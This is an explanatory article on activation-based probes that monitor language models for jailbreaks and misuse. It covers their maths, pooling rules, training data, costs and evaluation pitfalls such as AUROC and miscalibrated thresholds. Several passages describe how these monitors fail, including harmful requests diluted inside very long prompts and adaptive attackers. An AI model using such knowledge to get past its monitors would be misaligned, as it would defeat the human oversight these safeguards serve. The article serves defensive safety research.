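# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's activations: accuracy, base rates and adaptive attackers

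## What is an activation-based monitor?

An activation-based monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model handles a request, and flags exchanges (a user's input and the model's reply) that look like misuse. Developers worry most about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all report using such monitors on commercial models, alongside safeguards that classify the text itself. The monitors are appealing largely because they add very little computation, since the model already produces the internal states they read.

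### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The vector for "shell" starts out the same in a question about beaches as in one about hacking, but after a few layers the two differ because each carries information about its context. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, and it generates its reply one token at a time.

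A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights and σ is the squeezing function. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score is higher the further an activation lies along it.

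Such a simple rule can pick out the topic of a conversation, and even the intent behind it, because the model's activations already reflect these differences. To continue a text well, the model has to process a question about chemistry homework differently from a question about making a nerve agent, so the activations for the two must differ in some of its layers. In practice, a linear rule can often separate them. Anthropic found this in earlier work on "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. A linear rule on the activations could predict whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. That case was artificial because the researchers had planted the behaviour. Closer to the present use, Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

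A probe learns whatever in the activations goes along with the label "harmful" in its training examples, which could be intent, topic, or just the style in which people wrote the examples. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of its current system, compares the signal to a gut intuition that a request seems harmful, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that. The difference matters most in cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders, so a probe that had learned only the topic would flag the defenders too.

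### Jailbreaks, and why refusal training is not enough

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic notes in a proposed rating framework that some unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying, because a single strategy works on most harmful questions in a domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that a universal jailbreak spares the attacker the steeply rising effort of finding a new jailbreak for each turn.

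In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind assumed that refusal training was not robust enough to stop misuse. It has improved a great deal since. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks and 59% of the cyber attacks, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 97.3% and 91.5%. The case for monitors therefore has to rest on the attacks that still get through, and an attacker can keep trying. If each cyber attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much protection a high refusal rate loses when an attacker persists.

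A monitor helps here only if it does not fail on the same inputs as the model, so OpenAI keeps the safety training of its models in biology separate from the training of its classifiers. Anthropic's first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which judged text, caught most of the jailbreaks that got past a model's refusal training, reducing their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased the compute needed by 23.7%, which is a large part of why developers looked for monitors that need less.

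### Where a monitor can stand

A text classifier is a separate model that uses only text. An input classifier can block a request before the main model generates anything, but it has to predict what the reply will contain. An output classifier checks the text that would reach the user, but without the request needed to interpret it. An exchange classifier evaluates the input and output together.

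In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested these arrangements at Anthropic with human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A system with separate input and output classifiers had 13 serious breaches in about 695,000 attempts. A system with a single exchange classifier had 2 in about 226,000, less than half the rate, but cost 50% more to run. These counts are small, and if the true breach rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different models. Still, the result fits the reason for using an exchange classifier, which is that a reply can look harmless until it is read with its prompt.

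A probe can be used at any of these positions, because the model computes activations for both the prompt and the reply. Kramár and colleagues scored prompts only. Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that runs throughout the reply. Each activation depends on all the earlier tokens, including the prompt, so the probe can score the whole exchange without processing any text twice. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

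A drawback of probes is that each one depends on a particular model. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals, whereas a text classifier needs only the text and can be used with any model.

### One request, from prompt to response

Suppose a user asks a model with a probe how attackers exploited a flaw in web software to breach the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Kramár and colleagues give this as an example of a harmless request that resembles an attack.

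As the model processes the prompt's tokens, the probe uses the activations at a chosen layer to compute a score, say 0.82. Engineers have set a threshold in advance, say 0.75, and the monitor flags any prompt that scores above it. A threshold above 0.82 would not have flagged this user, but it would also have missed some real attackers.

The response to a flag is a policy choice. In the system that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 and kept for GPT-6 Astra, a flag pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In the Equifax case, the check should identify the reply as a historical account, and the reply resumes. If the user had persuaded the model to write a working attack on someone's server, the check should confirm the harm, and the system would block the rest of the reply.

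In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Anthropic's cascade uses a probe followed by a larger classifier. A false alarm from the probe causes at most a short delay for the user, unless the classifier makes the same mistake, so engineers can set the probe's threshold low. OpenAI also uses probes as topic filters. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and for GPT-6 Astra, they help identify conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and should go to a slower model that reasons about the safety policy.

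A flag from a monitor can lead to responses other than blocking. OpenAI may watch an account that repeatedly triggers its monitors more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it. Anthropic's biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 hand the conversation to a weaker model. To reduce false positives, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A flag also need not interrupt the user. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probes were used to detect cyber misuse of that model but blocked nothing, because only vetted defenders had access.

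### Who runs probes

Anthropic built its probe-based cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it in December 2025 in a month-long shadow deployment, where it scored live conversations without acting on them. In February 2026, the company added probes to flag cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time, and acknowledged that they would cause friction for legitimate security researchers (Fortune, 2026). Cyber Security News put the number of new probes at six. Google DeepMind's experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. In July 2026, OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not to the smaller Luna. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now lists linear probes among the ordinary methods of detection, alongside content filters,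 prompted language models and custom-trained classifiers.

These accounts come almost entirely from the developers. They are good evidence that probes are in use but weaker evidence of how well the probes work.

### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by missing an attack or by flagging a harmless exchange. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 exchanges pass through a monitor and 10 of them are attacks.

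| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All exchanges | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Some developers, including OpenAI, call it recall. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is attacks, here 0.1%.

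Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are attacks. In the table it is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. The monitor catches nine attacks in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a hundred, yet about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. Harmless exchanges outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real attacks. A base rate this low is plausible. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, although that figure counts one kind of bad output, not attacks.

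The flag rate is the share of all traffic, harmful or not, that the monitor flags, here 1.09%. It is easy to confuse with the FPR. Cunningham and colleagues report that their full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and Anthropic's announcement presents the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The figure is a flag rate because it includes any correct flags on harmful traffic. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, it is still an approximate upper bound on the FPR.

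### Attackers who adapt

The table's figures are for a fixed population of attacks. Some attackers don't adapt and send whatever jailbreak they found online. An adaptive attacker chooses what to send using knowledge of the monitor or feedback from it, such as a blocked reply. A TPR measured on last month's attacks may be a poor estimate of how often the monitor would catch an adaptive attacker.

Developers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much reading activations helps against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that its probes are harder to fool than a text-based defence, because attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The two teams built different systems and tested them differently, so each claim could be true of the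 system it describes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that its safety checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, some of it not obviously related to cybersecurity. Whether these interruptions are justified depends on whether the monitor catches enough attacks at a false-alarm rate users will tolerate, and on how long it can keep doing so once attackers adapt.

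## How is a probe built and trained?

To build a probe, engineers collect exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the monitored model, and record the activations. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to fit the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match the labels. This step is easy. Because an exchange has one label but may have thousands of tokens, engineers must decide how to combine the token scores into one. They also need training examples in which harmfulness is the easiest pattern to learn, and these are hard to assemble.

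### Fitting the weights

Call an exchange's label y, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and call its score p. Logistic regression looks for the weights that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the exchange is harmful, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the average most. The training program starts from arbitrary weights and improves them in small steps. Each step moves w towards the activations of harmful exchanges that score too low and away from those of harmless exchanges that score too high.

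The amount of training data varies a lot. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer and making 1,000 passes over the set. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless.

Activations need far more storage than text. If a model has 46 layers and each activation is a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the activations for a 3,000-token exchange take up about 25 megabytes for one layer and 1.1 gigabytes for all of them. Kramár and colleagues use one layer, so they save the activations to disk and can quickly try many probe designs on them. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe uses every layer, found it faster to run the model again during training than to move so much stored data.

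### From token scores to one score

Applying w and b to the activation xⱼ of a single token gives a token logit, zⱼ = w · xⱼ + b, which is the total before the squeezing function σ. A positive logit becomes a score above 0.5. The simplest way to get one logit from n tokens is to average them:

mean-pooled linear probe: f = (1/n) Σⱼ zⱼ

Averaging logits over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, most of them harmless code, and 50 consecutive tokens ask for something harmful. If the harmful tokens have a logit of +5 and the rest −1, the mean is (50 × 5 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000, or about −1. This corresponds to a score of 0.27, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses the attack. At these logits, the mean is positive only if more than one token in six is harmful, so the probe would catch the same request only in a prompt of fewer than 300 tokens.

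Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with dilution without changing the training. They fit the probe on means as before, but in use they keep a running average that favours recent tokens, and take its highest value:

exponential moving average (EMA): eⱼ = α zⱼ + (1 − α) eⱼ₋₁, with e₀ = 0, and f = maxⱼ eⱼ

Kramár and colleagues use this version, while the original applies σ to each token before averaging. With α = 0.5, the latest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Ten tokens into the harmful request, the average has risen from −1 to 4.99. But because recent tokens have so much weight, one stray token with a logit of +5 in a harmless prompt, perhaps the name of a toxin in a history essay, raises the average to +2.

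An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector uⱼ. The probe then has several "heads", each with a learned vector q that sets a token's weight and a learned vector v that sets its contribution:

attention probe: f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · uⱼ) (vₕ · uⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · uⱼ) ]

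An attention probe's score is still an average, so ordinary tokens can still dilute the signal from harmful ones. In the example, the harmful tokens would need about 400 times the weight of ordinary ones to bring the total up to zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, four times the weight would be enough, and training on short prompts does little to push the weight higher than that. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed most of the attacks in very long ones.

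Their MultiMax probe gives up averaging, and each head uses only its highest value:

MultiMax: f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · uⱼ)

Adding harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum taken over all tokens. Kramár and colleagues also gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. After about 2,500 designs, the system had produced one based on much the same idea.

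The maximum of rolling means is a compromise from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. It averages the logits in each window of k consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

maximum of rolling means: f = maxₜ (1/k)(zₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + zₜ)

A ten-token window inside the harmful request has a mean of +5, while a window containing one stray token has a mean of −0.4. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines this rule with attention, so each ten-token window gives a weighted average.

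| Pooling rule | 50 harmful tokens among 100,000 | One stray +5 token in a harmless prompt of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| Attention, with 400-fold weight on +5 tokens | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax, one head | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | +5.0 | −0.4 |

Taking a maximum creates the opposite danger, because every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless prompt has a million windows, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. Real windows overlap, so they are not independent and 63% is too high, but counting only the 100,000 ten-token windows that do not overlap still gives about 10%. The harmless long prompts that Kramár and colleagues used for testing average over 900,000 tokens, and one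 way of applying MultiMax flagged 44% of them.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, though the probe then misses more attacks, or by requiring the score to stay high for several steps. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that smooths its scores over eight tokens, sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text, and raises an alarm only after three consecutive steps above it. If the steps were independent, all three steps in a given run of harmless text would exceed the threshold about once in eight million times. Neighboring smoothed scores tend to rise and fall together, so false alarms are considerably more likely than that.

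The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and plain averaging detected "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical problems, better than rules based on a maximum. They attribute this to the stakes often depending on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues were looking for a short request that could be almost anywhere in a million tokens of code, where an average is close to useless.

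A probe can also use the activation at a single token instead of pooling. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information, and used the activation at the last token, which contains the information needed to answer. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such a suffix helps. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, on datasets not used in training. On three open models, asking the model to classify the input raised AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking it to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, worked about as well, while telling it only to read carefully did little. Classifying therefore seems to matter more than the categories used, although naming the real categories did help at strict thresholds. The gain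 was small on Qwen, where the probe's AUROC was already near its maximum.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's streaming probe is used after every token to decide whether the reply should continue, but its training labels describe complete exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues account for this mismatch in the loss function.

They begin by smoothing. At each position t, the probe averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, so that one odd token has limited influence. The loss compares each smoothed logit with the label of the whole exchange, but it gives the positions unequal weights:

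loss = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓ is the logistic loss from above. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position gets a large weight when the probe assigns it a high probability of being harmful.

The weights are there because many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Two conversations might share the same opening about fermentation before one turns to brewing beer and the other to growing a pathogen. Every position in the second is labeled 1, including the opening. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the probe gives the shared opening a score of 0.5, halfway between the two labels. A monitor trained this way would come close to flagging every question about fermentation.

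Suppose the probe gives the first 400 positions of a harmful exchange a logit of −3 and the last 100 a logit of +3, as a good streaming monitor should. With equal weights, the loss is 2.45, nearly all of it from the first 400 positions, so training would push their scores up. The softmax weights give those positions only 1% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.08.

The same weights heavily penalize false alarms. If a harmless exchange has 499 positions scored −3 and one scored +3, the +3 position gets 45% of the weight. The loss is 1.39, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. This heavy penalty suits live use, where a single flag can stop the rest of the reply. Weighting by confidence in either direction would not work, because it would raise the loss when the probe confidently scored the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

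The probe takes the activations from every layer, joined into one vector, so it can combine signals from different layers. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number.

Cunningham and colleagues removed these features one at a time and tested the resulting probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real chats in WildChat, a public dataset. The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both helped more. Smoothing windows of about 16 tokens worked best. The probe that used all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every probe with fewer layers did worse. Two losses based on a running maximum also did worse, perhaps because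 with a maximum the probe learns from only one position at a time.

These ablations support each part of the design, but only against a fixed set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results give little evidence about dilution or chance false alarms in prompts fifty times as long.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax weighting also lets a few sensitive terms decide the outcome, so a chemist's legitimate question can cause a false alarm. They instead average the eight highest window scores, and for harmless exchanges they add a penalty when the logits in the suspicious parts vary widely.

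On chemical-weapons data, this raised a summary score that emphasises low false-positive rates from 78.9 to 81.7 on Llama 3.1 and from 73.5 to 76.2 on Qwen3. The Llama gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the Qwen result is more convincing. The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring windows overlap and the eight highest can cover as few as 23 tokens. He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause problems.

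Changing the probe's input gave a larger gain. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to a running vector for the token, and most probes use this vector. On the chemical data, using the output of the MLP steps instead raised the same summary score by roughly 7 to 12 points. In biology, the best choice varied between models, and the gains were smaller.

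### What a probe costs to run

The earlier estimate of a few hundred thousand operations per token counts one multiplication and one addition for each number in the probe's input. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is 21,000 times as many. Even if the assumed dimensions were wrong by a factor of several, the probe would still need far less computation than the classifier. At two operations per parameter, the monitored model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent.

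How much computation a probe saves depends on what it is compared with. McKenzie et al. report that a probe on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model uses about a million times less computation than language models acting as monitors. He et al. compare parameters. Their probe on a Llama model has 262,000, while the add-on that turns the same model into a text classifier has about 90 million. That ratio of 344 understates the difference in computation, because the adapted model has to process the whole exchange again.

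An attention probe looks more expensive, since each new token changes the weight of every earlier one. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs no recomputation. For each head, the system stores the current average A and the sum Z of the exponential weights so far. When a token arrives with attention score s and value v, the update is:

Z_new = Z + exp(s)

A_new = A + (exp(s) / Z_new) · (v − A)

The computation per token and the memory stay constant. Suffix probes need more computation because the monitored model must also process the suffix. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use 3% of the model's own computation as an illustrative figure. David and Fomin consider the extra computation negligible for their 29-token suffix, which the system discards before the model replies.

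### Choosing the training data

A probe learns whatever goes along with its labels. This happens with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined a standard way of training probes to detect these attacks. The harmful examples were moments when an agent had just read an injection, and the harmless ones were other moments in the same conversations. Injections tended to come at predictable points and made the text longer, so a classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

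Probes trained on such data looked almost perfect in the standard test. Kale and Vishwanath then tested them on "clean twins" (the same moments without the injection) and on harmless notices formatted like an injection. In applications included in the training data, the median probe flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the notices. Adding such cases to the training data as harmless examples removed most of these false alarms. The table gives medians over six open models, with the type of classifier held fixed.

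| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Adding twins mainly reduces the probe's reliance on position, and adding look-alikes mainly reduces its reliance on formatting. In applications absent from training, however, the final probe flagged only 58% of plainly worded attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of this drop is due to the choice of threshold, because the final probe was better than the standard one at ranking those attacks above their clean twins.

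Developers of misuse probes use similar methods. Kramár and colleagues include harmless security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks. For their chemical data, He and colleagues had a language model write a harmful and a harmless request for each combination of rule, persona and situation. McKenzie and colleagues first asked a model for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, but particular words too often distinguished the two, so they used a simple word-counting classifier to find and discard the worst cases. Even so, their finished probe labelled a joke about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and labelled it low-stakes when they deleted "emergency".

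He et al. blame false alarms partly on pooling, because earlier probes still raised them despite plenty of harmless technical data. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that use a single token, so pooling can't explain those probes' errors. Developers probably have to fix both the pooling and the training data.

Real attacks are often much scarcer than harmless traffic. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether to discard harmless examples to keep the two classes equal. With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for both spam and dishonest answers. With 50 or more positives, it made almost no difference. Doubling the positives with synthetic copies from a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many copies made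 the probes worse, possibly because they began to learn the language model's style. These numbers are probably optimistic for jailbreaks, since spam is a much easier concept than a disguised request for a weapon.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run can also help. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe trained on synthetic data by adding as few as 32 such examples.

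Two probes with the same design and data can differ because training starts from random weights. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the starting point matters little, but probes with neural networks or attention can reach different solutions. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Compared with the median run, the chosen run reduced the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, though the reduction for a typical design was only 0.3 points. By comparison, replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best architecture reduced the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%.

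The obvious way to fix failures on long prompts is to train on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues did this with an attention probe, training cost 22 times as much. At the dimensions assumed earlier, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, so the training set no longer fits in the processors' memory and engineers have to move it in and out in pieces. The probe had a weighted error of 2.38%. AlphaEvolve's best design, trained only on short prompts, reached 2.53%, although the search that produced it had used some long prompts for validation.

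## What does a ROC curve show, and what does it hide?

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless exchanges. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacks caught (the true-positive rate, or TPR) against the share of harmless exchanges flagged (the false-positive rate, or FPR) at every possible threshold. Papers on probes commonly summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC). For a monitor on live traffic, AUROC can be badly misleading, because nearly all of the area lies at false-positive rates that no developer would accept.

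### Drawing the curve

Suppose a probe gives four attacks the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless exchanges the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 1, the monitor flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past an attack's score moves the curve up by a quarter, and lowering it past a harmless exchange's score moves the curve right by a fifth.

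| Threshold just below | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the curve divides into five columns, one for each harmless exchange. Each column is a fifth wide and as tall as the share of attacks that score above that exchange. Two of the four attacks outscore the harmless exchange at 0.70, three outscore the one at 0.40, and all four outscore the other three, so the area is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.85. This equals the share of pairs, each made of one attack and one harmless exchange, in which the attack scores higher (17 of 20). AUROC is therefore the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless exchange, with a tie counting as half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed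 this for medical images, where the pair is a diseased patient and a healthy one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on the base rate, since neither the TPR nor the FPR does. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show where to put the threshold or how the detector performs at that threshold.

### The usable part of the curve

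At the 0.1% base rate used earlier, even an FPR of about 1% meant that eleven in twelve flags were wrong. Anthropic's full system flags only 0.05% of traffic. A developer with similar needs would choose a threshold in the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, where the FPR is below 1%. That strip can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

AUROC, the area under the whole ROC curve, reveals little about how a monitor performs at a low false positive rate (FPR). A hypothetical monitor that catches no attacks at any FPR below 1% and all of them above it has an AUROC of 0.99. A second that recognises half of all attacks with no false alarms and guesses at random on everything else has an AUROC of 0.75. At an FPR of 0.1%, the second monitor catches half of the attacks and the first catches none.

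Researchers in data privacy ran into this problem with membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple method that was right 60% of the time on a balanced test but did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time. They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the left edge is visible. Researchers in that field have largely followed this advice. In a later example from *ImpMIA* (2025), two methods both had an AUROC of about 0.81 on the same images, but one failed at low FPRs.

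A simple model gives a feel for what an AUROC might be worth. Assume that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attack scores follow the same bell curve shifted up by d. Then, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR at a given FPR = Φ(d − z), where z is the point that a share FPR of harmless scores exceed

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is also 2.33, which is the middle of the attack scores, so the monitor catches half of the attacks. For an FPR of 0.05%, the threshold rises to 3.29, and most attacks score below it.

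| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 86% |

A small increase in AUC, from 0.99 to 0.999, therefore raises the share of attacks caught at the strictest setting from half to 86%. Real scores are not normally distributed, though, and the far left of the curve depends entirely on the few harmless exchanges with the highest scores, so the actual TPR can be much higher or lower than the table suggests.

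### Four detectors on public jailbreaks

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on jailbreak detectors. It tests four detectors that use a model's internals. The tests cover twelve families of published jailbreaks on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters), but no adaptive attackers.

One detector is an ordinary linear probe on a single layer. HiddenDetect measures how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with refusals. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in response to it, with the gradients for known safe and unsafe prompts.

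Much of the study is about the fourth, MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK uses a bank of reference prompts, some harmless and some malicious. At each layer, it finds the harmless references whose activations are nearest to those of the new prompt and counts how many malicious references are nearer still. The counts form a sequence from the first layer used to the last. An outlier detector, fitted only to the sequences of harmless prompts, then flags any sequence that looks unusual. Zhang and colleagues reported a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5% on Llama-2.

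### A threshold set on the wrong traffic

To aim for an FPR of 5%, engineers score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues first did this with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They then kept the same threshold and measured the FPR on harmless ToxicChat prompts, which come from real chatbot users.

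| Model | MTK: FPR on real users | Linear probe: FPR on real users | Linear probe: mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Linear probe: mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

MTK raised between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to about 5% but lowered the detection rate, as the last two columns show. Much of the probe's apparent detection rate had depended on a threshold that flagged one in six real users.

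Chance explains little of this excess. The sampling error from setting a threshold on only 200 prompts would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model were above that. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat did not produce the same excess. Obvious jailbreaks among the supposedly harmless prompts don't explain it either, since removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers from WildChat, the other set of real conversations, changed the results very little.

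This happened partly because Dolly prompts were also among the harmless examples used to build MTK and to train the probe. Both detectors therefore gave new Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts written in other styles. This overlap can't be the only cause, because GradSafe uses no Dolly prompts and still reached 30.4% on Mistral. A text-only baseline, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model (its perplexity), also exceeded the budget on all four models.

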